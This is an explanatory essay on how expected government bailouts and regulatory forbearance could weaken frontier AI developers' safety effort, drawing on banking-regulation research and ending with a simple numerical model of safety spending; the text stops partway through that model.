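# Expected bailouts and expected regulatory forbearance as causes of moral hazard in AI developers

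## What moral hazard, bailout and regulatory forbearance mean

Moral hazard occurs when a person or company takes less care because it expects someone else to bear part of the loss if things go wrong. For example, a driver with full insurance against car theft has less reason to lock the car or think about where to leave it overnight than a driver without insurance, because the insurer will pay for a replacement. This can happen even if the driver is honest and doesn't want the car stolen. Moneyterms' *Moral hazard*, a short entry in a financial glossary, uses this example to explain why most policies include an excess, the first part of each claim, which the driver has to pay. The driver then has more reason to take care, because a theft would still lose them some money.

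A state can take the insurer's place when a company is important enough. Managers normally avoid reckless risks partly because they could lose their jobs if the company failed. Investors ask for higher returns from riskier businesses and, past some level of risk, refuse to invest. Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, argued that a general policy of rescuing failing companies would weaken both pressures. The state also tends to be a poor insurer, since it often charges no premium and sets no excess.

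This problem may now arise with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A government could want to protect one of them for economic reasons: lenders, suppliers, data-centre builders and business customers would all lose money if a large developer collapsed or had to switch off its models. It could also have strategic reasons, since armed forces want the technology and governments worry about rival states getting ahead. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, noted that US administrations of both parties increasingly saw the industry as critical to national security and the economy, and argued that this made state help after a disaster more likely. (Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and wants insurers to have a larger role in AI safety.)

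Governments have rescued companies other than banks for reasons like these. In 1971 the US Congress authorised up to $250 million in loan guarantees for companies whose failure would seriously hurt the economy. The aircraft maker Lockheed was seeking exactly that amount, and according to Block no other company ever received help under the law. *Towards a Principled Approach for Bailouts of COVID Distressed Critical Systemic Firms* gives examples from the COVID-19 pandemic: Germany rescued the airline Lufthansa, France helped the carmaker Renault, and the US Treasury bailed out YRC Worldwide, a defence contractor.

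A state can protect a frontier AI developer by rescuing it when it runs out of money (a bailout) or by declining to restrain it when its conduct is unsafe (regulatory forbearance).

### Why the expectation matters more than the event

A developer decides how much to spend on safety long before anyone knows whether there will be an accident or a financial crisis, so it can only guess what the state will do. Its expected protection is the chance of bailout or forbearance that it assumes when it makes such decisions. Moral hazard depends on this guess, even if it is wrong. A company that wrongly counts on a rescue may cut corners for years. An unexpected rescue cannot have made anyone careless beforehand, though it will lead other companies to expect rescues.

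Such beliefs don't need a legal basis. Block cites a 1991 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, on Fannie Mae and other enterprises with ties to the federal government. The government had no legal duty to protect their creditors, but the auditors concluded that the creditors were behaving like government-insured bank depositors.

A state can try to prevent moral hazard by announcing that it won't help, but when a crisis comes, it may be better off helping than keeping its promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained this with the example of a flood plain. Suppose that society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but that once the houses exist, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. If people were sure that the government would never build the levees, they would live elsewhere. But they expect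 the government to protect the houses once they are there, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, gave a similar example about disaster relief, in which officials warn that flood victims will get nothing, people build anyway, and the officials pay after a flood and a public outcry.

Kydland and Prescott also gave a two-period model. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ the choices of private parties in each period, and π₁ and π₂ the government's policies. Private choices respond to policy through the functions X₁ and X₂, and x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period and then does what is best sets π₂ so that

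(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in the first period would set π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of expected policy on earlier private choices, multiplied by what those choices are worth to society. For AI, x₁ is a developer's safety effort (the money and time it spends, and the revenue it forgoes, to make a serious accident less likely) and π₂ is the generosity of the state's later help. A government that decides during the crisis leaves the extra term out, because it can no longer change the safety effort. In this model, even a competent, honest government that makes the best available decision each time gets a worse result than if it had committed to a policy in advance. The problem goes away only if safety effort does not respond to what developers expect, or if more of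 it would be worth nothing to society.

Casey and Posner (2016), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, give the example of a bailout that is worth making because it costs the government $5 billion and prevents social losses of $100 billion. In a crisis, a minister who had promised no bailouts would have to accept the $100 billion loss to keep the promise.

Threats of enforcement have the same problem. Buol and Vaughan imagine supervisors who announce that they will close any bank whose capital (the owners' stake) falls below 5 percent of its assets. Closing a bank is expensive, so when one does fall below the line, supervisors may leave it open if they have discretion. Bankers who foresee this are more likely to let their capital fall. Similarly, an AI regulator may threaten to stop any model that fails a safety test, but when a widely used model fails, stopping it would cut off millions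 of customers and help a foreign competitor.

Governments have tried to rule out future bailouts. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress stated in the preamble of the Dodd-Frank Act that one purpose of the law was to end bailouts. Casey and Posner report that a former Treasury Secretary later admitted the law would not do so, and Block, in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, called future interventions inevitable if economic conditions became dire enough. A legislature that has banned bailouts can still vote for one later. Trout holds that governments cannot credibly commit to letting a critical sector fail, or to leaving the victims of a major disaster without relief.

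It isn't clear that a binding ban on bailouts would be good policy. Keister, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in a model of bank runs that a ban makes financial institutions too cautious from society's point of view and may leave the economy more prone to crises, while a tax on short-term borrowing can do better. Buol and Vaughan argue that discretion is valuable when events are hard to predict, as long as officials are independent enough for people to believe their warnings. AI is very hard to predict, so there is a good case for leaving officials some discretion, even though this creates some moral hazard.

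### What counts as a bailout

A bailout is state money or guarantees that keep a company, its owners or its lenders from bearing the full loss of a financial failure. Legal scholars disagree about what counts. Casey and Posner include only help given after the fact, when the government gives a loan, cash or something else of value to a company that cannot raise money elsewhere and has no legal right to the help. They class a guarantee given before the investment as a subsidy, and deposit insurance as insurance, because banks pay premiums for it and depositors have a right to the payout. Block defines a bailout by its purpose, as any government assistance designed to keep a distressed company from failing. This includes schemes set up years ahead and "covert" bailouts such as special tax breaks, import tariffs and relief from costly regulation.

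For the study of moral hazard, Block seems right to count standing guarantees as bailouts even though they are given before a company is in trouble, because a company can rely on a signed guarantee at least as confidently as on a rescue it merely hopes for. The covert category is less helpful because it counts relief from regulation as a bailout, which makes it impossible to ask which of the two does more harm.

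### What counts as forbearance

Regulatory forbearance is a public authority's choice not to use its power to restrain, penalise or shut down a company. Most of the literature on it concerns banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, defines forbearance as "the act of refraining from enforcement of regulatory action" in *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a chapter on ways of dealing with failing banks. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) more bluntly calls it "leniency or indulgence". For an AI developer, the power that matters most is restraint, meaning an order or binding condition that stops or limits the training, release or operation of a model, whether imposed before or after harm occurs.

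An authority can forbear only if it has a power it could use. If no law lets anyone stop a developer from training a dangerous model, a regulator that watches it happen is not forbearing. The developer may behave much the same in either case, but filling a gap in the law requires legislation, while officials can end forbearance by changing how they use existing law.

Forbearance is also different from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can cause forbearance, but an honest regulator can forbear too. Buol and Vaughan stress that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even for public-spirited officials with good tools and little uncertainty. A regulator may let an unsafe model run because it sincerely believes that stopping it now would do more harm than good, so appointing a more honest regulator would not solve the problem.

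Reasonable discretion is harder to separate from forbearance. No prosecutor brings every possible case, and Casey and Posner describe US law enforcement officials as having enormous freedom to decide whether to act at all. The difference lies in the reason for holding back. If a regulator examines a model, finds the risk acceptable and allows the release, it has exercised judgement, because it had no grounds for using its power. If it finds the risk too high, or takes care not to find out, and allows the release because the developer is too important to stop, that is forbearance. A rough test is whether a small company with the same model would have got the same answer. The test is hard to apply because officials may not give their real reasons, and because an argument about national security can be a genuine part of weighing the risks or a pretext for ignoring them.

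Forbearance may still be right in some cases. The FDIC chapter reports both the view that regulators should never use it and the view that it can work for well-managed banks with a reasonable chance of survival, if supervisors watch them closely and end the relief when conditions pass a set point. In the 1980s the FDIC gave 334 small banks, mostly in farming communities, temporary relief from its capital and loss-accounting rules on similar terms. Most were insolvent or nearly so, but by the agency's own count only about a fifth later failed. It helped a lot that the farm slump turned out to be temporary.

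### How the two protections compare

| | Bailout | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The company cannot pay its debts or raise new money | The company's conduct, or its model, gives an authority grounds to act |
| What the company would otherwise lose | Its assets, including the stakes of its owners and lenders | The right to train, release or run a model, with the revenue and the lead over competitors that go with it; or a fine |
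| Which body grants it | A body that controls public money, such as a legislature, treasury or central bank | A body that holds a legal power over the company, such as a regulator or prosecutor |
| When it acts | Usually once the company is in financial trouble, though a guarantee may come earlier | At any point, from before training until after an accident |
| Who gains | Lenders and trading partners; owners and managers only if the terms spare them | Owners, managers and the research programme, which carry on as before |

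A bailout usually requires more action from the body granting it than forbearance does. According to the Cato Institute, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury carry out bailouts of financial institutions in the United States. A company outside finance may need an act of Congress, as Lockheed and Chrysler did. In either case, someone has to find the money and answer for it in public. Forbearance may only require an inspector not to open a file, so outsiders can find it hard to detect.

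Governments can also demand something in return for a bailout. When Congress guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1979, it required at least $1.43 billion in other help from the company's banks, workers, suppliers and others with a stake in it. The government later made $311 million by selling rights to buy Chrysler shares that it had taken as security. Casey and Posner recount that in 2008 and 2009 the government wiped out most of the equity in the insurer AIG and all of it in General Motors, while AIG's creditors and trading partners lost nothing. Those cases give owners little reason to look forward to a bailout, but forbearance usually takes nothing from them. Forbearance can also benefit officials. Kane and Yu argue that keeping losses off the books protected the careers of senior regulators during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

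The difference between bailouts and forbearance that matters most for safety is probably timing. A bailout deals with the financial results of a failure that has already happened, while forbearance can come before an accident, when a regulator withholds an order that might have prevented it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a government guarantees loans for new chip plants that will supply AI developers, much like the proposal behind the 2025 dispute over a federal backstop. Casey and Posner would call this a subsidy, since nobody is in trouble yet. It still contains a bailout of the lenders, who get their money back even if the plants fail and so have less reason to ask whether demand for the chips will last. The plants' owners can lose their whole investment. A developer that buys the chips may pay less for them, but the guarantee does not cover its debts if it goes bankrupt. The arrangement contains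 no forbearance unless officials later hesitate to restrain the developer because they would then have to pay out on the guarantee.

A cap on liability partly fits the definition of a bailout. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to hold $60 million of private insurance, provided up to $500 million of additional government cover, and limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Block calls this a bailout arranged in advance. The government cover clearly fits the definition. The cap fits less well because it involves no state money, and victims would bear any loss above $560 million. The effect on the company is much the same, since both protect its assets. Neither is forbearance, because federal regulators kept the power to revoke an operator's licence. An AI developer with capped liability could also lose the right to run its models.

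The effect of a federal law that overrides state rules depends on what replaces them. If Congress substitutes federal rules of similar strength and an agency enforces them, developers get one rulebook instead of many and no protection from regulation. If Congress puts nothing in their place, the result is strictly an absence of rules rather than forbearance, because the states no longer have a power they could choose not to use. But Congress can also grant regulatory relief. In 1981 it gave steelmakers, and no other industry, extra time to comply with the Clean Air Act because they were in economic distress, which Block counts as bailout by regulatory relief. A developer that expects Congress to remove any rule that becomes costly is in nearly the same position as one that expects an agency not to enforce it, so the expected override affects its safety choices much as expected forbearance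 would.

Prosecutors show forbearance when they think they could win a case but drop it because of what a conviction would do to the company. Dropping a case because the evidence is weak is ordinary discretion. Even clear forbearance protects the developer only partly, because a regulator can still order it to withdraw the model and anyone harmed can still sue.

State relief for victims looks least like protection for the developer, because the money goes to other people. Casey and Posner put disaster relief near the borderline of their definition, since its purpose is often humanitarian. It protects the developer only to the extent that it covers what the developer would otherwise have had to pay for, which may include emergency containment work as well as compensation. Trout discusses this as charity hazard, which is moral hazard that arises because people expect the state to give relief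 after a disaster without having charged for it in advance. If the state bills the company afterwards, most of the protection disappears. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received little charity in the end, though they relied on the government's emergency services and funds in the meantime. In a very large accident, the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm. It then loses everything it has whether or not the state helps the victims, so the relief saves it nothing.

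Nationalisation can bail out some of the people with a stake in a company and not others. Suppose that the state takes over a failing developer, cancels the owners' shares and keeps the models running. The shareholders get no bailout, but the lenders do if the state honours the company's debts. The research programme benefits most, since the staff return to the same models with a richer backer. How much moral hazard this prospect creates depends on what the people making safety choices want. An investor who wants a return has strong reason to avoid a takeover, while a founder who mainly wants the work to continue might see it as a safety net. The takeover also involves forbearance if officials leave an unsafe model running that they would have shut down under private ownership. Any state shareholding gives them a financial reason to do so.

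Governments sometimes use forbearance to carry out a bailout. Casey and Posner describe how US regulators in the savings and loan crisis persuaded solvent lenders to buy insolvent ones by promising not to enforce certain rules against the buyers. The government handed over no cash in this "disguised bailout".

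## How bailouts and forbearance worked together in banking

Banks have had both kinds of protection for decades, so economists have had time to work out what each is worth to a bank's owners. Deposit insurance works like a bailout arranged in advance, and forbearance determines how long a bank can keep using it after becoming insolvent.

### Deposit insurance as an option

*An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) showed that deposit insurance gives a bank's owners something much like a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. An investor who owns a share and a put at $100 can still sell the share for $100 after its price has dropped to $60, and keeps the whole gain if the price rises. Under deposit insurance, the owners can in effect sell the bank's assets, which are mostly loans, to the insurer for the amount the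 bank owes its depositors. If the assets are worth less than that, the owners can walk away and the insurer has to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) describes a failing bank as one that "puts its assets to the FDIC".

Suppose the insurer audits the bank on a set date and closes it if its assets have fallen below its deposits. The insurer then pays the larger of zero and the shortfall. Merton valued this promise with the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options. Leaving out dividends, the guarantee is worth, per dollar of deposits,

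g = Φ(σ√T − h) − (V/D)Φ(−h), where h = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T).

V is the current value of the assets, D the value of the deposits, T the number of years until the audit, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility σ is roughly how much the assets' value tends to swing in a year. *Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance* (Laeven 2002) lists the main assumptions, which are that the insurance covers all of the bank's debt and that asset values follow geometric Brownian motion, a random path with no sudden jumps.

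For a bank with assets of $105, deposits of $100 and an audit in one year, the deposit guarantee is worth about $0.45 if asset volatility is 5 percent. If the bank switches to riskier loans and volatility rises to 10 percent, the guarantee is worth about $2.06. If its premium stays the same, the bank gains about $1.60 at the insurer's expense by taking more risk. US banks paid a flat premium rate in the early 1980s.

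Putting off the audit for a second year also raises the value of the guarantee, from $0.45 to about $1.05 with volatility back at 5 percent. *Contingent Claim Analysis of Risk-Based Capital Standards for Banks*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, sets the option's expiry at the next date on which supervisors can declare the bank insolvent. Supervisors who put off that decision therefore give the owners a longer option.

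### Why the closing date matters

A closure rule is the condition under which a regulator shuts a failing bank. If a supervisor could watch a bank's assets continuously and close it the moment its net worth (assets minus debts) reached zero, the assets would just cover the deposits and the insurer would pay nothing. Maude and Perraudin (1995) point out in *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom* that the guarantee would then have no value to the bank's owners. The owners would bear every loss themselves, so the guarantee would no longer subsidize risk-taking.

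Bennett, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued in 1984 that the insurer doesn't need to time closures perfectly, as long as it closes banks at zero net worth on average. Shareholders would then bear the full expected cost of extra risk and would want a higher return for it, which would give the bank a reason to limit its risk.

The reasoning depends on asset values falling gradually. If a bank's assets can drop from $105 to $70 overnight, even the quickest supervisor will find a $30 shortfall.

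Bennett gives several reasons why supervisors tended to act late in practice. Nobody knows exactly what a loan is worth until someone buys it. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money, so an insolvent bank may go on paying its bills for a long time. The FDIC also had no legal power to close a bank at the time. Only the agency that had chartered the bank could do so, and that agency did not have to pay for the losses. When Franklin National Bank was failing in 1974, the FDIC accepted a delay of several months while officials looked for a buyer. Uninsured creditors withdrew their money during the delay, and the bank replaced it with Federal Reserve loans that the FDIC had agreed to repay.

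Between 1934 and 1983 the FDIC lost $2.4 billion on failed banks, $2.2 billion of it after 1980. Bennett treated this as a minimum estimate of the subsidy, because it leaves out insolvent banks that were still open.

### Adding forbearance to the price

Ronn and Verma (1986), in *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, applied Merton's model to real banks. Outsiders cannot observe the true value or volatility of a bank's assets, but they can see its share price. A share works like a call option, a right to buy, because the owners get whatever remains after the bank pays its debts. Ronn and Verma used this relationship to estimate the assets' value and volatility from share prices.

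They also allowed for a lenient insurer, which closes a bank only if its assets fall below 97 percent of its deposits. If the assets are between 97 and 100 percent, the insurer puts in enough capital to make the bank solvent. Laeven calls this capital forbearance, but it is also a bailout, because the insurer hands over money. The distinction hardly matters to the owners, who keep their bank either way despite a shortfall of up to 3 percent. The model's weak point is the 97 percent threshold, which Maude and Perraudin describe as difficult or impossible to observe.

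*Forbearance and valuation of deposit insurance as a callable put* (Allen and Saunders, 1993) separated the two protections more clearly. It models deposit insurance as a put option with no expiry date. A bank's owners could exercise the option at any time by closing the bank, though they would rarely want to. The insurer has the right to "call" the put by closing the bank first. Forbearance means giving up that right or using it late.

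Hwang, Shie and colleagues (2009), in *The pricing of deposit insurance considering bankruptcy costs and closure policies*, set out the resulting formula. If a is the bank's assets per dollar of deposits and ā is the level at which the regulator closes it, the guarantee is worth

i = (1 − ā)(a/ā)^(−γ), where γ = 2r/σ²

and r is the risk-free interest rate. Suppose a is 1.05, r is 5 percent and σ is 10 percent. A regulator who closes the bank at ā = 1 makes the guarantee worthless. At ā = 0.97 it is worth about $1.36 per $100 of deposits. If the regulator never acts, the owners do best by holding on until assets fall to about 91 percent of deposits, and the guarantee is worth about $2.15. The promise to depositors is the same in all three cases, so the whole difference comes from forbearance.

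Hwang and colleagues found two problems with the model. It assumes that regulators stick to their closing point for all but the very largest banks, but they often don't. It also gives a riskier bank a lower premium once risk passes a certain level. Adding bankruptcy costs to the model fixes the second problem. These costs can be large. In a set of 412 US bank failures that Hwang and colleagues cite, losses averaged 30 percent of the failed bank's assets, and direct expenses came to another 10 percent.

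Such costs can lead an honest regulator to close banks as late as a captured one would. Maude and Perraudin note that this makes the two hard to tell apart. They also describe a model in which the two protections support each other. Without a subsidy, a regulator can keep a failing bank open only as long as its shareholders will cover its losses. A subsidy gives the shareholders a reason to stay, so the regulator can delay closure longer.

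### A bet that only the owners want

Delay in closing an insolvent bank is dangerous. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If the regulator closes it now, the insurer loses 5 and the owners get nothing.

Suppose the regulator leaves the bank open, and the managers put everything into a venture that is equally likely to leave the bank with 115 or 65. If the venture succeeds, the depositors are paid in full and the owners have 15. If it fails, the owners again get nothing and the insurer pays 35.

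| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt closure | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet succeeds | 115 | 15 | 0 |
| Bet fails | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| Average of the bet | 90 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The bet loses 5 on average, so nobody would take it with their own money. The owners still prefer it because their expected gain is 7.5, while holding the 95 in safe assets would leave them with nothing. The bet raises the insurer's expected loss by 12.5.

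A well-capitalised bank would refuse the same bet. If the bank has assets of 130, its owners have 30 without the bet. The bet would leave the bank with either 150 or 100, so the owners would have either 50 or nothing, an average of 25.

The insolvent bank needs both protections to gamble. If deposits weren't insured, depositors who suspected the shortfall would withdraw their money and leave the managers nothing to bet with, and a regulator that didn't forbear would close the bank before they could place the bet. In this example, deposit insurance alone costs the insurer 5, and most of the damage comes from combining it with forbearance.

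### The savings and loan crisis

In the 1980s, US regulators delayed closing many insolvent savings and loan associations, or thrifts. Thrifts took deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply, the old loans lost much of their value and the thrifts had to pay more for deposits. By 1982, according to Kane and Yu, 415 thrifts were reporting that they were insolvent.

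The thrifts' insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), couldn't afford to close the insolvent ones. Hundtofte (2017) reports in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* that FSLIC had $6 billion and 34 employees in 1980, while dealing with all of its insolvent thrifts would have cost more than $25 billion. Regulators instead let them stay open by lowering the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 4 percent and then 3 percent, and by relaxing the accounting rules. New laws also let thrifts make riskier kinds of loans and compete harder for deposits, and the limit on insured deposits rose from $40,000 to $100,000, so insolvent thrifts could take more risks with more insured money.

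DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance And Thrifts*, studied the cost of delaying action on insolvent thrifts. They took the 996 thrifts that did not meet capital standards at the end of the 1970s and estimated the cost of dealing with the insolvent ones at once. They compared this with the actual cost of those regulators had closed by July 1992, plus the projected cost of others likely to close. Waiting cost significantly more, and Kane and Yu put the difference at $6 billion to $12 billion.

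A study of only the thrifts that eventually failed will overstate the cost of forbearance, because it leaves out those that recovered. DeGennaro and Thomson avoided this by following the whole group. Kane and Yu cite research showing that 68 of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982 were solvent again by 1987. Some of those 68 had raised outside capital, which a strict regulator would have required anyway.

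Kane and Yu studied the years 1985 to 1989, partly to test a claim that by 1986 it was too late to reduce the losses by much. They estimated each thrift's market value from its quarterly reports and measured the cost of delay against a rule requiring a thrift to be recapitalised, sold or closed once its net worth fell to zero or below. This cost rose on average, though not every year.

Kane and Yu report, however, that Benston and Carhill used the same quarterly reports and concluded that forbearance had turned out profitable for taxpayers, largely because many troubled thrifts chose not to take excessive risks. Most of the evidence still suggests that delay was expensive, but it doesn't show that every insolvent thrift gambled.

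Hundtofte studied how forbearance affected the wider economy. Comparing states with more and less forbearance could mislead, because regulators may have been more lenient where they expected a recovery. Hundtofte therefore looked for differences in forbearance unrelated to economic conditions in the 1980s. Some states had offered charters for savings banks since before the twentieth century. The FDIC insured these banks and had more money and staff than FSLIC, so those states tended to see less forbearance. Hundtofte also used differences in how quickly regional supervisors closed thrifts.

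States with more forbearance first had a property boom, with more high-risk lending and faster growth in house prices. After normal rules returned in 1989, they had a deeper slump, with a cumulative fall in real GDP of more than 3 percent relative to other states. Other banks in the same areas as the protected thrifts also moved into riskier lending. An insurer that counted only its own payouts would have missed both effects. Hundtofte presented the findings as preliminary, but the same pattern appeared in comparisons of counties on either side of state borders.

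### Expecting a rescue in Germany

The thrift studies mostly measure what happened after banks got into trouble. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, tested whether banks take more risk beforehand because they expect a rescue. Their data covered 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006, including every capital injection and every merger that regulators arranged for a distressed bank. The rescue money came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, so the study provides evidence about expected rescues in general, not specifically state-funded ones.

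Dam and Koetter tested whether banks with a higher expected chance of rescue were more likely to end up in distress. Comparing rescued with unrescued banks would not have answered this, because only banks in trouble get rescued. They therefore first used the distressed banks to estimate what made a rescue likely, and from that calculated the chance of rescue that every bank, including the healthy ones, could expect.

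Estimating how expected rescues affect a bank's risk-taking requires something that affects rescues without directly affecting how much risk the bank takes. The study used regional politics and differences between the bodies involved. For example, rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states that had often rescued banks before. Past rescues seem a less convincing choice than elections, since a state's rescue record might reflect lasting features of its economy that also affect risk. The result held up in many other versions of the analysis, though.

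The published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, found that raising the expected chance of rescue by two standard deviations increased the probability of distress from 6.6 percent to 9.4 percent. The working paper had reported an increase from 6.2 percent to 9.9 percent. The published increase of over 40 percent is substantial, but it results from a very large change in expectations, from about a 38 percent chance of rescue to 89 percent in the simplest version of the model.

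The working paper also examined whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Measures aimed at managers (rejecting proposed directors, limiting managers' responsibilities or appointing an officer to oversee the bank) reduced the extra risk that came from expecting a rescue. Fines also reduced it, but by less. Warnings, which supervisors used more often, did not reduce it. Neither did restrictions on business, such as bans on new loans or dividends, though they may have reduced risk in other ways.

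These results about supervision are less secure than the main finding. When Dam and Koetter measured risk in other ways, the effect of actions against managers disappeared, while the effect of fines mostly remained.

### Distressed banks that became more careful

Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) found in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* that distressed banks on average reduced their leverage (their borrowing relative to the owners' stake) and their observable risks. This was true in both periods they studied, 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014, which included financial crises and had different sets of rules. If the betting example described most banks, they would have taken more risk as they approached insolvency.

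Several things could outweigh a bank's temptation to gamble. Managers may fear for their careers, regulators may press the bank to cut back, and a banking licence can be worth a lot if the bank survives. In the related value effect, a company takes more care because protection makes its survival worth more to it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an insolvent bank will always gamble. It is compatible with the German results because Dam and Koetter measured how expecting a rescue affects all banks, most of them healthy, while Ben-David and colleagues studied banks already in distress. A bank could take too much risk in good times because it expects help, then become cautious once it is in distress and supervisors start paying attention. If supervision is part of the reason for the caution, banks might be less cautious under a more forbearing regulator.

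Even when most banks are careful, a few that gamble can also greatly increase the insurer's losses. Suppose five banks like the one in the example stay open, and only one takes the bet while the other four hold safe assets. The insurer's expected loss is 37.5, compared with 25 if it had closed all five immediately.

### What carries over to AI developers

The incentive to gamble could arise in any company whose owners keep the gains from a risky decision and have little left to lose. A frontier AI developer that is nearly out of money might release a model with doubtful safety tests because success would save it. As in banking, it would need both funding and a regulator that let it go ahead. Its investors have no deposit insurance, so they have more reason than depositors to question its decisions or withdraw their money, unless they expect the state to rescue them. Hundtofte's finding about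 neighbouring banks suggests that leniency towards one developer could also make its competitors less careful.

A closure rule would be much harder to apply to AI developers. A bank's net worth is measured in money, and zero is a natural threshold for closure. Even so, supervisors disagreed about what loans were worth and usually closed banks too late. An AI regulator would have to rely on evidence such as safety tests and incident reports, which have no common unit and no obvious threshold. A developer could dispute almost any threshold the regulator chose, and a regulator that wanted to wait could easily find a reason to.

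Bank losses are also financial, so an insurer with enough money can repay depositors in full, while some of the harms people fear from AI are irreversible. The models behind the closure rule assume that the value of a bank's assets falls gradually, which lets a watchful supervisor step in before anyone but the bank's owners loses money. A serious AI accident might come with no gradual decline beforehand, and closing the developer afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

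Officials also learn from delay differently in banking and AI. When a deposit insurer waits too long, it eventually has to cover losses, which researchers can compare with the cost of acting earlier. If an AI regulator allows a dangerous release and nothing goes wrong, there are no losses to measure, and the regulator may mistake the developer's luck for low risk.

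## How an expected bailout changes a developer's safety effort

German banks took more risk when they could expect a rescue, but banks already in distress often became more careful. An expected bailout could likewise raise or lower an AI developer's safety effort. The effect depends heavily on which kind of failure would bring the rescue, and a small model shows why.

### A model with invented numbers

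All amounts in the model are in billions of dollars. A developer about to release an AI system must decide how much to spend on safety, x. If it spends nothing, the chance of a serious accident is 2 percent. Spending lowers the chance to 0.02e^(−x), so each extra billion removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. An accident would cost society H = 10,000 and wipe out the company, which is worth V = 800 to its owners. The owners think there is a chance b that the state would fully compensate them. The model has no regulator who could order the developer to spend more.

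The developer chooses x to minimise its safety spending plus its owners' expected loss:

x + 0.02e^(−x)(1 − b)V.

It stops when another dollar of safety work would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar. This happens when 0.02e^(−x)(1 − b)V = 1, which means that

chance of an accident = 1 / [(1 − b)V].

In other words, the risk that the developer accepts is one divided by what its owners expect to lose in an accident.

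| | Owners' expected loss in an accident | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bailout expected (b = 0) | 800 | 2.8 | 0.125% | 12.5 |
| Even chance of a bailout (b = 0.5) | 400 | 2.1 | 0.25% | 25 |
| Developer bears all the harm | 10,000 | 5.3 | 0.01% | 1 |

A 50 percent chance of a bailout doubles the risk of an accident. If a developer's owners are more than about 94 percent sure of a bailout, they spend nothing on safety.

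The exact doubling comes from the formula for risk, which assumes that safety spending works very well. If the risk fell more slowly, as 0.02/(1 + x), the same bailout would raise the chance of an accident by about 41 percent, from 0.5 to 0.71 percent.

### The gap before any bailout

Even if it expects no bailout, the developer spends 2.5 less than it would if it bore all the harm, and an accident is 12.5 times as likely. Expecting a bailout reduces spending by only another 0.7. Most of the shortfall arises because the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't lose more than the 800 it is worth, so it ignores the other 9,200 of harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986.

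The bailout still adds 12.5 to society's expected harm, slightly more than the 11.5 from judgment-proofness, because cutting safety spending does more harm when the developer already spends too little.

Trout describes an opposing effect. A company that would go bankrupt after an accident pays for safety partly with money that its victims would otherwise get, so safety costs its owners less. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. At an accident risk of 0.125 percent, a dollar of safety work costs the owners about 99.9 cents.

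Whether real developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but many AI start-ups could not, given their finances in 2025. Harm of $10 trillion would exceed the market value of any of these companies at the time.

Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem, and asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. They probably would not, but the model also predicts little change when the accident is very large. Raising V from 800 to 820 lowers the risk only from 0.125 to 0.122 percent.

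A weakness of the model is that founders may care about more than money. Suppose the people in charge would count a disaster as a loss of 5,000 on top of the company's value of 800, because of the deaths or the damage to their life's work. An even chance of a bailout would then raise the risk by only about 7 percent, since the state can restore the 800 but not the 5,000. An expected bailout is most dangerous when the people who make safety decisions care mainly about the value of their shares.

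### A rescue that excludes accidents

Now suppose that the state would rescue the developer after a commercial failure, such as a credit freeze or a collapse in demand, but would leave the owners to bear their losses after an accident. Suppose also that the company would be worth 1,000 if it were certain to survive, but is worth only 800 because it has a one-in-five chance of running out of money. The promise of a rescue raises V to 1,000. The owners then have more to lose from an accident, so they take more care, and the chance of an accident falls from 0.125 to 0.10 percent.

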